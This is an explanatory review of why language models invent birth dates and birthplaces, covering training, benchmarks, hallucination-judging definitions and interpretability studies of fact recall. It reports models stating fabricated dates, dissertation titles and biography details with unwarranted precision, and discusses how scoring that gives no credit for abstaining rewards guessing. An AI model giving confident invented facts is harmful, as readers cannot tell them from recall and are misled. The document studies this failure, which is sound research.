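# Why language models invent birth dates and birthplaces: recall from memory, fabrication and lookup

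## What counts as recall and what counts as fabrication

A large language model is a computer program that produces text. When people ask one a factual question about a person, such as when a composer was born or where a chemist died, it sometimes repeats a fact from the text it was trained on. At other times it gives a specific date or town that nothing in that text supports, and the two kinds of answer look alike.

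In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking DeepSeek-V3, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author and a researcher at OpenAI. The prompt, sent on 11 May 2025, asked for the day and month, and only "if you know". In three attempts the model output 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01 (3 July, 15 June and 1 January). Kalai's birthday is in autumn, so all three answers were wrong. Someone who asked only once would have seen a single date, with no sign that the model would give a different one on a second attempt. Three attempts with one model are too few to show how often this happens.

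### How a model comes to produce a date

DeepSeek-V3 has about 600 billion weights, or parameters: numbers that its developers set during training and that stay fixed while people use it. The software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far, the weights yield a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and starts again. This is next-token prediction, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities at each step:

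$$P(\text{answer}) = P(t_1) \times P(t_2 \mid t_1) \times P(t_3 \mid t_1, t_2) \times \cdots$$

Here $t_1$ is the first token of the answer, $t_2$ is the second, and so on. Each factor is the probability that the model assigns to a token given the question and the earlier tokens. The model generates a date one token at a time, and because each token is sampled at random from these probabilities, the same question can produce a different date the next time.

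The probabilities come from pretraining, in which developers run the model over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjust the weights so that the tokens that really came next get higher probabilities. The usual penalty for a prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual text. If the text contains somebody's birthday, a model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 days incurs a penalty of ln 365, about 5.9, while a model that puts 99 per cent on the right day incurs 0.01. Einstein's birthday appears so often that training can bring the penalty close to zero. For a birthday about which the model has learned nothing, an even spread gives the lowest penalty on average, since favouring one day would be wrong 364 times in 365. The software still has to pick from that even spread, so the answer names a specific day.

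OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the web article accompanying the paper, explains for lay readers that the training text also has no labels marking statements as true or false. The model gets only examples of fluent writing.

Pretraining yields a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the successor to the 2025 paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues consider how such a model would continue "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on…" if the birthday never appeared in its training text. They expect it to spell correctly but invent the date, even if every sentence in that text was true. Spelling and the form of a date follow patterns that recur millions of times, but a particular person's birthday does not follow such a pattern.

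Developers then train the base model further, using example conversations and rewards for better answers, to turn it into an assistant. This post-training can teach a model to abstain, which means to answer "I don't know" or otherwise decline to give a value. DeepSeek-V3 had gone through post-training, and the words "if you know" in the prompt allowed it to abstain. However, the prompt did not specify what to write if the model didn't know, and the required format, a bare date, left little room for an answer such as "probably autumn".

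### Recall, fabrication and luck

*Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the term parametric memory for what training leaves in the weights, as distinct from text in the user's prompt and outside documents that a system fetches while answering. Parametric recall means producing a fact from the weights alone, much as a student answers in a closed-book exam. In retrieval, the system fetches documents and answers from them.

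Fabrication means giving a specific value that no learned association with that person supports, even if the value happens to be right. Hallucination, the more common term in the literature, usually refers only to false output. OpenAI, for example, defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements. That definition excludes an invented date that happens to be right, but includes a wrong date that the model learned from an inaccurate website. Kalai and colleagues mention a common alternative that covers any output not grounded in the training data or the prompt, which is closer to fabrication.

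An imaginary village architect was born on 12 May. If his obituary gave that date and the model learned it, the answer "12 May" is correct recall. If the newspaper misprinted the date as 21 May and the model learned that, the answer "21 May" is still recall, although it is wrong. Kalai and colleagues say that real training text inevitably contains errors and half-truths, so models must sometimes recall false dates. If the model learned nothing about the man, any date it gives is a fabrication, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right. If the model were asked about 3,650 such people, about ten of its answers should be right by chance, but they would still be fabrications.

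A check against the facts therefore cannot establish where an answer came from. *When the Text Is Silent* (Wang and Song, 2026) describes a test in which three commercial models read short texts about a person and assigned labels such as occupation, age bracket and country. The models were told to use only what the text stated or clearly implied. Some texts gave none of this information, such as one that mentioned only that the person had joined a community choir, and the correct label was then "cannot determine". When the name in such a text belonged to a celebrity, GPT-5.6 Luna assigned the celebrity's occupation 17.0 percentage points more often than it did for an invented name, the age bracket 14.9 points more often and the country 6.8 points more often. Of these unsupported labels, 98.6 per cent were true of the celebrity, so a fact-checker would have passed nearly all of them.

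The task in that experiment restricted the model to the text, so it was not supposed to draw on memory. Memory is a legitimate source when someone asks for a birthday, and the problem there is an invented date. In both cases, you can't tell where an answer came from just by knowing whether it is true.

### Birthdays, birth years and birthplaces

How well a model can answer without recall depends on the question. Apart from rare hints such as the name Noël, nothing else about a person indicates the day and month of their birth. Kalai and colleagues treat birthdays as "arbitrary facts", meaning that their mathematical model sets each correct answer at random, independently of the others. Learning every other birthday in the world would therefore not help a model predict the remaining one. OpenAI compares this to working out a pet's birthday from its photograph, where no advance in image recognition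 would help. Much the same is true of the day and month of a death.

A person's other attributes give clues to their birth date and birthplace. A footballer who played for a first team in 2010 was very probably born between about 1975 and 1992, so even a random year from that span has roughly a one in eighteen chance of being correct. A name may suggest a country, and a profession and a period together narrow the possibilities further.

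| Attribute | What else about the person bears on it | What a guess without recall can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Day and month of birth | Practically nothing | One chance in 365 |
| Year of birth | Occupation, years of activity, contemporaries | Often the right decade, seldom the exact year |
| Place of birth | Name, language, nationality, place of work | Often the right country, seldom the right town |
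| Nationality | Name, place of work | Often the right answer |

In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) try to separate these routes to an answer. In their leading example, a model completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden". It may have learned where the children's author was born, or it may have learned that people with Swedish-sounding names tend to come from Sweden. A model may also answer from the phrasing alone. The words "was born in" precede "London" so often in training text that a model may give London as the birthplace of an Adam Doe it has learned nothing about.

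To collect clear cases of answers given without recall, researchers put invented names into questions about seven kinds of fact, since no model can have memorised anything about a person who does not exist. They kept the answers that stayed among a model's top three predictions across at least five rewordings of the question and that matched a known shortcut, such as relying on the origin of the name. This produced 8,352 examples from GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, and 9,224 from Meta's Llama 2 13B. A consistent answer therefore does not prove recall. Both models are old, and a current assistant may well decline to answer about an unfamiliar name, but any model can still learn the link between Swedish names and Sweden from its training text.

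Saynova and colleagues call this "heuristics recall". By the definition above it is fabrication, because the association is with the name, not the person, though it has more basis than an arbitrary date. The line between recall and fabrication is not sharp. A model that has learned that a particular woman sat in the Swedish parliament might infer that she was born in Sweden. That inference draws on something the model learned about her, but it is still not recall of her birthplace.

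The confusion has also affected research. Earlier studies of where models store facts used 1,209 statements that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, and treated the correct answers as recall. Saynova and colleagues examined the statements and judged that 510 of the answers probably relied on shortcuts and that 365 concerned facts too obscure for the model to have memorised.

A right answer is thus much better evidence of recall for some attributes than for others. Suppose that a model has learned the fact in half the cases, that whatever it recalls is right, and that it guesses in the rest. A correct birthday is then 365 times as likely to come from recall as from a guess. If guesses at the country of birth are right half the time, a correct country is only twice as likely to come from recall, and a third of the correct countries are guesses. Within a single attribute, a correct answer is likewise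 better evidence of recall when it is more specific. A model could guess from Lindgren's name that she was born in Sweden, but the name gives no clue that she was born near the small town of Vimmerby.

### What the reader sees

All this helps a researcher who already has the right answers. An ordinary reader asks because they don't know the answer. The date they get may well be true, but it is unverified until they check it against a source outside the model.

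People are poor at judging whether a chatbot's answer is correct from the answer alone. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Participants had to study it for at least half a minute, then rated its accuracy from 1 to 5. Correct answers averaged 3.78 and incorrect ones 3.63. Among participants who saw a signal of the chatbot's confidence, high or low, the signal affected ratings about as much as the answer's correctness did. These questions gave readers some basis for judgment; the wrong physics answer, for example, multiplied where it should have divided. A stranger's birthday gives them no such basis, so there is little reason to expect them to do better with one. Checking the answer would help, but in a separate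 survey of 1,000 chatbot users by the same team, only 14 said they always did so.

A precise date makes matters worse, because among people precision usually does indicate knowledge. Someone who names 30 September as a birthday has normally read or heard it, and someone who hasn't will say so, or say "sometime in autumn". In *The power of precise numbers*, Zhang and Schwarz (2013) trace the inference from precision to knowledge to Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, by which listeners expect speakers to say only what they have grounds for and to give no more detail than the purpose requires. Speakers do tend to give finer detail when they are confident, and listeners rely on it more. In experiments by the psychologist Daniel Oppenheimer and his colleagues, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me*, volunteers judged people who answered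 a geography question with "20.85 miles" to be more confident than people who answered "21 miles". In a price-guessing game, they preferred advice from people who said $63 to advice from people who said $60.

Zhang and Schwarz told 112 participants that a DVD player sold for either $29.75 or $30 and asked what the shop had paid for it. When the price came from the retailer, participants guessed a cost $4.70 below the precise price but $8.20 below the round one. When a computer program had supposedly averaged the prices of several shops, the precision made no difference, presumably because people don't think such a program chooses its words. A chatbot is also a program, but it answers in sentences, as the retailer would. The experiment doesn't show whether readers treat a chatbot more like the retailer or the averaging program.

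A language model can produce an exact date such as "30 September" in a few tokens, whether or not any fact lies behind it, whereas a person needs a source or has to bluff deliberately. The model can add supporting detail just as easily. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, they got three different titles, each with a year, and every title and year was wrong. Such detail may reassure readers without informing them. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), longer explanations raised people's confidence in a model's answers but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

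Researchers have proposed four explanations for why models invent birth dates and birthplaces. The first is that the fact was too rare to learn, such as a birthday that appears only in one obituary. Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum error rate from the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. The second is that the weights hold the fact but the question fails to bring it out. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) takes this position and describes recall as "the bottleneck" in its subtitle. The third is that the model recognises a name and treats that as knowing the fact, so it gives a date where it would have abstained for an unfamiliar name. The fourth is that training and scoring reward guessing, because a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" favours a model that always gives a date.

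## How often models get dates and places right

Researchers have measured very different error rates for birth dates. In one test, GPT-4 gave the exact birth date for 99 of 100 well-known people. In another, a dozen small models gave the exact date in about one of every hundred answers. Some of the gap comes from differences in the people and models tested, and some from what each team counted as an error.

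### Famous and little-known people

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's main models at the time, for the birth dates of 400 public figures. They took the names from a dataset of Wikipedia biographies and counted how often each appeared in a sample of about 3.6 billion words of web text. They then chose 100 people from each of four ranges: at least 2,000 mentions, 200 to 1,999, 20 to 199, and 5 to 19.

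The four sets had the same birth dates. The eighteenth person in each, for example, was born on 27 September 1972. A model that just tends to give common dates would be equally accurate on every set, so any difference in accuracy must come from who the people are. McCoy and colleagues also left out names that several people on Wikipedia share, since a model might otherwise give the birth date of someone else with the same name.

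An answer counted as right only if the day, month and year were all correct. GPT-4 got 99 per cent of the birth dates right for the most-mentioned set of people and 23 per cent for the least-mentioned set. GPT-3.5 got 99 per cent and 9 per cent on the same two sets. McCoy and colleagues show results for the two middle sets in a graph without figures. With 100 people in each set, chance could move GPT-4's 23 per cent by about eight points in either direction, which is much less than the 76-point difference between its two scores.

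A guess at the day and month has about one chance in 365 of being right, so luck explains almost none of the 23 per cent, and GPT-4 must have learned those dates. The other 77 people also had their birth dates on Wikipedia, which was very probably in the training text, so an encyclopedia entry often wasn't enough. We can't tell from the experiment how much text would have been enough, because OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's training text, which must be far larger than the sample, and because McCoy and colleagues counted mentions of the name, not of the birthday.

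The scoring gave no credit for partly correct dates. GPT-4 output 16 November 1960 for the Dutch cyclist Jacques Hanegraaf, who was born on 14 December 1960, and this counted as a miss. The model may have learned his birth year, or it may have guessed 1960 from when he raced. Answers with no date also counted as misses, so the 77 misses may include refusals as well as wrong dates.

### Wrong answers and declined questions

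Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Head-to-Tail*, asked 14 models 18,171 short questions like "where was the basketball player Michael Jordan born?" and counted wrong answers separately from refusals. The questions covered films, books, academic work and a wide range of subjects from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia. The prompt told the model to answer briefly and to write "unsure" if it wasn't confident, and included an example question whose answer was "unsure".

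The researchers measured popularity with whatever data each source offered, such as votes on the film site IMDb or citations of a paper. They ranked the subjects and split the list into three groups, each with a third of the total votes or citations, so the groups differ greatly in size. Among people in film, 34,903 were popular, 87,645 were middling and the remaining 7.1 million, or 98 per cent, were obscure. Each group got the same number of questions.

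The table gives results as percentages of questions for ChatGPT (a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5) and LLaMA 33B, an open model from Meta. Empty answers count as declined.

| Subjects | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong | ChatGPT declined | LLaMA right | LLaMA wrong | LLaMA declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 29.4 | 17.2 | 53.4 | 26.0 | 72.8 | 1.2 |
| Middling | 21.9 | 14.6 | 63.5 | 19.8 | 78.7 | 1.5 |
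| Obscure | 9.5 | 10.5 | 80.0 | 8.8 | 88.6 | 2.6 |

ChatGPT and LLaMA gave about the same number of right answers. On the remaining questions, ChatGPT mostly declined to answer, while LLaMA nearly always gave a wrong answer. Sun and colleagues suspect that differences in later training explain this. What the models had learned can't explain it alone, because they had similar scores for right answers.

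ChatGPT gave fewer wrong answers as the subjects became more obscure, but only because it more often declined to answer. For someone who already has an answer, the relevant figure is the error rate among the questions it did answer, which was 37 per cent for popular subjects and just over 50 per cent for obscure ones.

Even for the top tenth of the popular group, ChatGPT got only 35 per cent right, far below the 99 per cent for famous people's birthdays. A biography usually gives the birth date in its first line, but many of the questions in *Head-to-Tail* concerned details that a text about a famous subject may leave out, such as the sister college of Trinity College, Oxford. Fame therefore helps only with facts that people tend to mention when they write about the subject. Common kinds of fact were not reliably easier than rare ones, however. On DBpedia questions, ChatGPT got 18.6 per cent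 right for common attributes and 22.3 per cent for rare ones. Sun and colleagues suggest that when a database records a rare attribute, it's often for a well-known subject.

Larger models did only slightly better. Right answers rose from 12.1 per cent in the LLaMA version with 7 billion parameters to 17.8 per cent in the one with 65 billion, while wrong answers stayed at 80 per cent or slightly more. All these models date from 2022 or 2023, so their scores are a poor guide to how a current assistant would do. The drop in accuracy from popular to obscure subjects is more useful because it appeared in all 14 models.

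### Dates, birthplaces and nationalities

Most of the questions in *Head-to-Tail* weren't about births. In *A Wikidata-Based Framework to Measure Cross-Lingual Bias in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Iferroudjene, Poggel and colleagues (2026) asked separately about date of birth, place of birth, citizenship and occupation. They tested 12 fairly small open models, with 7 to 16 billion parameters, released between May 2024 and December 2025. The questions covered 2,079 dead writers, politicians, actors and other creators, each with entries in at least nine language editions of Wikipedia. The researchers told the models to give the date of birth as YYYY-MM-DD with no explanation, and didn't mention the option of declining.

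Only 1.0 per cent of the answers had the exact date. Another 1.2 per cent had the right year and month, and 7.2 per cent had only the right year. In 79 per cent, the date was properly formed but the year was wrong, and 2 per cent just repeated the letters YYYY-MM-DD. The paper reports 276,480 answers, but 12 models, nine languages and 2,079 people should give 224,532. An error of that size would hardly change such lopsided results.

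Among the answers with the correct year, 23 per cent also had the correct month, compared with the 8 per cent expected by chance, and 10 per cent had the whole date correct. This suggests that the model recalled some dates, but in many answers it had at best learned or inferred the year.

Iferroudjene and colleagues interpret this as "close-enough" retrieval, in which a model finds the approximate period but misses the exact value. That seems generous, because the wrong years were off by a median of 37 years, and 39 per cent of them by more than 50. These questions gave only a name, which seldom reveals the century, so a small model that has learned nothing else about the person has very little to work from.

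The 12 models scored much higher on birthplaces and citizenship than on birth dates. On a scale from 0 to 1, their averages ranged from 0.00 to 0.09 for birth dates, 0.45 to 0.70 for birthplaces and 0.69 to 0.88 for citizenship. But a wrong town in the right country earned 0.8 points, so a model that always named the right country and never the right town would earn more per answer than the best model's average. The birthplace scores therefore don't show for how many people the models had learned the town of birth. The scores do fit the expectation that a country is easy to guess.

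Other evidence also suggests that dates are a weak point. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined errors in running text to prepare a new test of error detection. They used FActScore, a 2023 method that splits a generated text into short single statements and checks each one. Software then picked out items such as names, dates and numbers, and the researchers calculated what share of each kind appeared in false statements. That share was particularly high for numbers and dates. It was also notable for people and man-made things, while the written summary doesn't single out places.

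This method counts every item in a false statement as hallucinated. If a model writes that Marie Curie was born in 1870, three years too late, both her name and the year are counted, though only the year is wrong. This probably inflates the rate for people, since most statements in a biography name someone. The ranking of people and dates is therefore rough, but there is still evidence that false statements often contain dates.

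### The language of the question

Iferroudjene and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether the language of a question affects the answer. They asked about every person in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Polish and Russian. For each language, they included a group of 231 people who had spoken or written it. They matched the groups on how many Wikipedia editions covered each person, so that differences in fame wouldn't be mistaken for differences between languages.

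Arabic questions got the lowest scores on every kind of fact. German and English did best for birth dates, but those scores were so close to zero that the differences matter little in practice. Models didn't reliably do best when the question was in the person's own language. Questions about Arabic-speaking people often worked much better in English or German than in Arabic.

Iferroudjene and colleagues broke down the variation across 81 combinations of question language and person's language. For birthplaces, the question's language accounts for 63 per cent of the variation and the person's language for 27 per cent. For birth dates, the question's language accounts for 28 per cent and the person's for 45 per cent. Citizenship also depends slightly more on the person's language. The abstract calls the question's language the dominant source of variation, but of these three facts, that is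 true only for birthplaces.

Every model scored highest on birthplaces when questioned in Italian, but the wording of the prompts may be responsible. The English prompt asked for a city, while the Italian one asked for the *paese* of birth. *Paese* can mean either a village or a country, and the correct country alone earned most of the credit.

The language effect is relevant to the second of the four explanations, that a model may have learned a fact but not give it in response to a particular question. If a model gives the right town in English and a wrong one in Arabic, it has probably learned the town. The averages don't show how often models did this for the same person, and each model answered each question only once, so some differences may be due to chance.

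### One man's biography

None of these tests covers the large commercial assistants of the past two years. In *MonperrusBench* (2026), Martin Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, tested many of them on the facts of his own life. Between April 2025 and February 2026 he gave each model the same prompt, "biography of Martin Monperrus", and marked every false statement himself. He isn't widely known, so a model couldn't rely on great fame, and he has no known namesakes it could confuse him with.

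The abstract mentions 29 models, but the table of results has 33 rows. Thirteen models made no false statements, among them GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. An open OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, made at least ten, and the others made between one and nine. GPT-4 has seven errors in the table and eight in the text.

GPT-4 and gpt-oss-20b both invented a birth date for Monperrus, who reports the false year as 1978; he was born in 1981. Several models also got his doctorate wrong, giving the year as 2007 or 2009 instead of 2008, or the university as Lille or Bordeaux instead of Rennes 1. These are plausible guesses for a French computer scientist of his generation. They are much closer than the birth years from the small open models in the multilingual study, probably because the larger models had learned something about his career.

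It's hard to say which models did best, because the prompt let each one choose what to include. A model asked for a date of birth has to give one or decline, but a biography can leave it out. The longest response, from gpt-oss-20b, had the most errors and was eight times as long as the shortest, from GPT-5 nano, which had none. A score of zero errors may therefore mean that a model had learned a lot about Monperrus or that it wrote very little. Qwen3-235B, which doesn't appear in the table, replied that there was no widely recognised figure of that name. Monperrus accepts this as true but considers it a different kind of failure.

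Newer and larger models weren't always better. GPT-4o made two errors, while the smaller GPT-4o mini made none. A preview of Gemini 3 Pro made four, while the earlier Gemini 2.0 Flash made none. The test used one prompt about one person and took one answer from each model, so these differences could easily be due to chance. But it does show that some recent models could write about a little-known man without inventing anything, while others from the same months invented a good deal.

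### What counts as an error

Checking answers by hand takes a long time, so researchers often use another language model as the judge. Monperrus tried this, giving each judge a list of the false statements he had already found. On a scale where 1 means that the judge found every error and raised no false alarms, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.93 and GPT-4o mini scored 0.29. In most tests the judge has only a short reference answer instead of such a list, and its verdicts then depend heavily on its instructions.

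Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, compared two definitions of hallucination. Under the first, an answer is hallucinated if it contains any claim the reference answer doesn't support. Under the second, it is hallucinated only if it contradicts the reference or contains a specific false claim. Suppose the reference answer for someone's birth is "1981" and a model writes "March 1981, in Lyon". If the month and town are right, the answer is a hallucination under the first definition but correct under the second. If the town is wrong, the answer is a hallucination under both, even though the year is right.

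For the experiment, three small open models each answered the same 300 questions from general-knowledge tests, giving 900 answers. A human annotator labelled all the answers by the second definition, consulting outside sources when necessary. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of them and mostly agreed. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from 2026, then judged all 900 answers twice, once with instructions based on each definition. The table shows the percentage of answers labelled as hallucinated.

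| Model that wrote the answers | Human annotator | GPT-5.4, first definition (support) | GPT-5.4, second definition (truth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 44.7 | 81.0 | 47.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.0 | 79.3 | 37.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 51.0 | 99.0 | 58.7 |

With the same judge and the same answers, Gemma's hallucination rate was either 38 or 79 per cent, depending on the definition of hallucination. Nearly all the extra cases were answers that the human annotator had accepted as correct. Added detail seems to explain many, but not all, of these false alarms. When Valjakka and colleagues deleted such detail, the share of correct answers that a judge wrongly flagged fell from 52.9 to 23.2 per cent. The choice of judge also mattered. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, given the instructions for the first definition, stayed within seven points of the human count for all three models, apparently because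 it interpreted the instructions less strictly. A published hallucination rate therefore means little unless the definition and the judge are also reported.

The type of question also changes the rate. Human checkers counted 72.3 per cent of answers as hallucinated on questions that require several facts at once, compared with 30.3 per cent on ordinary trivia. A question about a birthday is closer to trivia in form, but these averages combine famous and obscure subjects, so they don't show the rate for either.

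For a bare date, the two definitions nearly always agree because the answer contains no extra claims. Scorers must still decide how much credit to give a partly correct date. McCoy and colleagues gave no credit for GPT-4's answer for Hanegraaf, which had the right year but the wrong day and month. The scoring that Iferroudjene and colleagues used would have given it half a point.

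## How a birth date is stored in the weights, and what comes out when it is not

A language model stores what it has learned about a person in its weights, the same numbers it uses for grammar, spelling and many other facts. The weights contain no readable list of names and birthdays. To study how a fact gets into the weights and why a model sometimes fails to reproduce it, researchers train small models on invented people, so that they know every sentence about each person in the training text.

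### A hundred thousand invented people

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) used a program to generate 100,000 fictional people. Each had a unique name and a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. A sixth attribute, the city of work, depended on the employer's headquarters. There were 67,200 possible birth dates (200 years of twelve 28-day months) and 200 possible birth cities, all in the United States. Nothing else about a person gave any clue to the birth city, so a model that had not learned it from that person's biography could guess it only about once in 200 tries.

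Each biography had six sentences, one per attribute, always in the same order, starting with the birth date. The program picked one of about 50 wordings for each sentence. Only the first sentence gave the full name, as in "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996", and the others used a pronoun.

The researchers trained a GPT-2-type model with 124 million parameters on these biographies for 540 passes. By the end, it predicted the first token of each attribute correctly more than 99 per cent of the time. They then trained it on questions and answers about half of the people ("What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?") and tested it on questions about the other half. It answered only 9.7 per cent correctly. A model more than five times as large also failed after 1,350 passes.

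The model could reproduce the facts when given the biography up to the point where each one appeared, so they were in its weights. A fact stored this way is an encoded fact. If the model fails to give it in answer to a direct question, that is a recall failure.

A language model computes a long list of numbers, or vector, for each token it processes. To see what had gone wrong, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to predict a person's attributes from the vector at a given point in the biography. The classifier got the employer right only about 2 per cent of the time early in the text, but nearly 100 per cent of the time just before the employer's name. The model had apparently learned something like "the person who was born on 2 October 1996 in Princeton and studied communications at MIT works for Meta", and a question that gives only Anya's name leaves out most of those details.

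Birth dates did better than the other attributes, at 33 per cent, because the date always came straight after the name.

Varying the biographies changed the results enormously:

| Biographies of each person in the training text | Right answers about people in the test half (%) |
|---|---|
| One, in the fixed order | 9.7 |
| One, with its sentences shuffled | 4.4 |
| Five wordings, all in the fixed order | 41 |
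| One wording, in five shuffled orders | 70 |
| Five wordings, each shuffled | 96.6 |

Shuffling a single biography gave slightly worse results, probably because the birth date no longer regularly followed the name. With five shuffled versions, the name was the only thing that reliably came before each attribute. The classifier could then predict nearly all six attributes from the vectors before any of them appeared in the biography.

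In one variant, Allen-Zhu and Li shuffled the sentences but kept the birth date just ahead of the birth city. The classifier predicted the city much better once the date had appeared, so the model had partly tied the city to the date instead of the name. The same could happen with real people, since encyclopedias tend to give the birthplace right after the birth date.

Most people don't have five biographies, but a model may recall facts about them more accurately if it is also trained on people who do. When Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people with five varied biographies each, whom they call celebrities, accuracy for people with a single shuffled biography rose from 4.4 to 86.8 per cent, although the text about them hadn't changed. Adding general text from Wikipedia and books instead didn't have this effect. Training on the celebrities seems to have led the model to attach facts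 to names for everyone.

Questions in the training text help too. A model that saw the biographies and questions mixed from the start got 86.6 per cent right, even with one biography per person. Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, found the same pattern in three larger models, with roughly 3 to 4 billion parameters, which they trained further on 10,000 invented people. Mixed training beat training in separate stages by more than 38 percentage points, though both methods stored the biographies in the weights. In the Llama model, they compared the vectors that the biography and the question produced for one attribute. The two were similar enough for recall in 76 per cent of cases after mixed training and in 20 per cent after training in stages.

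These experiments show that a model can reproduce a sentence perfectly and still be unable to answer a question about it. A commercial model shouldn't fail as badly as the one that scored 9.7 per cent, because web text contains both celebrities and questions. The second explanation deals with how often it still fails.

### How the facts arrive

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tracked a model with 44 million parameters as it learned from similar biographies of 64,000 invented people. The model saw about 32 biographies of each person during training. A program wrote a new one each time, with the sentences in random order and the person's name in every sentence. The tests used wordings the model hadn't seen for that person, so it couldn't succeed by repeating a memorised sentence.

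The model learned in three phases. In the first, which was very short, it learned that a date follows "was born on" and that no date is much more common than another. Its predictions were then as good as they could be without information about individuals. In the second phase, they stayed at that level, and the model still got almost no facts right. The length of this phase grew nearly in proportion to the number of people. The model learned which date went with which name only in the third phase.

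A model can see many biographies during the plateau and learn nothing about anyone in them. Zucchet and colleagues' explanation is that training can't correct the right weights until the model has learned to look back at the name when it predicts a date. Until then, the corrections go partly to irrelevant words. To test this, they recorded which words a model looked back at once it had finished the second phase. They then imposed that pattern on a new model from the start of training, and the new model had no plateau.

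Having some people appear more often in the training data shortens the plateau, because the model can learn to look back at the name from those few people. But it then takes longer to learn about everyone else. In a run with 128,000 people, 8,000 appeared eight times as often as the rest. By the end, the model got the attributes of those 8,000 right, but only around half of the attributes of the others.

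The models in these experiments were trained only on biographies, whereas *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) mixed the biographies of 320,000 invented people with ordinary web text. When biographies made up a fifth of the mixture, a model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of the facts, even after encountering each person about 3,000 times. It began to learn them when the share rose above about 30 per cent. The model only had to complete sentences such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", so the facts it missed had never been stored, rather than stored but hard to retrieve.

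Gu and colleagues explain this by limited capacity. Training lowers the total penalty for wrong predictions, and a small model lowers it more by using its weights for patterns that recur across the web than by storing one person's birthplace. The threshold falls as models grow, so a share that is too small for a 70-million-parameter model may be enough for a large one. Large models would need a low threshold to learn such facts from Wikipedia, which makes up less than 0.1 per cent of the training text of OLMo 2, a recent family of models.

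### From the name to the answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL has 48. Every token starts out as a vector, and each layer adds two things to it:

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector of token $i$ after layer $\ell$. The term $a_i^{\ell}$ comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The term $m_i^{\ell}$ comes from the feed-forward part of the layer, which works on each token's vector separately. After the top layer, the model turns the last token's vector into probabilities for the next token. Since only attention moves information between tokens, the name can affect the answer only through attention.

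Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tried to find where in the stack of layers a fact enters. They gave GPT-2 XL 1,000 factual statements to complete, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should end in "Seattle". They first ran the model normally and recorded all its vectors. Then they added random noise to the name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Finally, they repeated the noisy run, restoring one original vector at a time. Most restorations had little effect, but restoring the vector of the name's last token at layer 15 recovered 8.7 of the lost points. Restoring only the feed-forward contribution at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring only the attention contribution recovered 1.6.

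From this, Meng and colleagues proposed that the feed-forward parts of the middle layers work as a memory that takes in a vector representing a name and outputs facts about the person or thing named.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, filled in the rest of the route. They studied GPT-2 and GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Applied to "Karl Popper was born in", the process would go like this:

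1. The vector at the end of the name collects associations, mainly from the feed-forward parts of the lower layers. For the composer Ferruccio Busoni, the words closest to this vector in GPT-J included "music", "piano" and "composition". In the upper layers, close to half of the 50 nearest words were ones that Wikipedia uses in passages about the subject.
2. Attention carries the rest of the sentence, "was born in", to the last token. That token's vector now reflects what kind of fact should come next.
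3. Attention in the upper layers picks out the matching attribute from the name's vector and copies it to the last token. The output stage turns the result into probabilities for words.

Geva and colleagues tested this route by blocking the last token's attention to earlier words. Blocking its attention to the name in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking its attention to the other words lowered it by 35 to 45 per cent, with the largest effect in lower layers, so information about the kind of fact requested reaches the last token before the fact itself.

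They analysed only the first token of each answer. A full date has several tokens, so a model can get the month right and the day wrong. They also selected statements that the models completed correctly, and saw the third step in only about 70 per cent of them. Saynova and colleagues later examined the same 1,209 GPT-2 statements, and many of those answers probably came from shortcuts. The route may therefore describe some guesses as well as recall.

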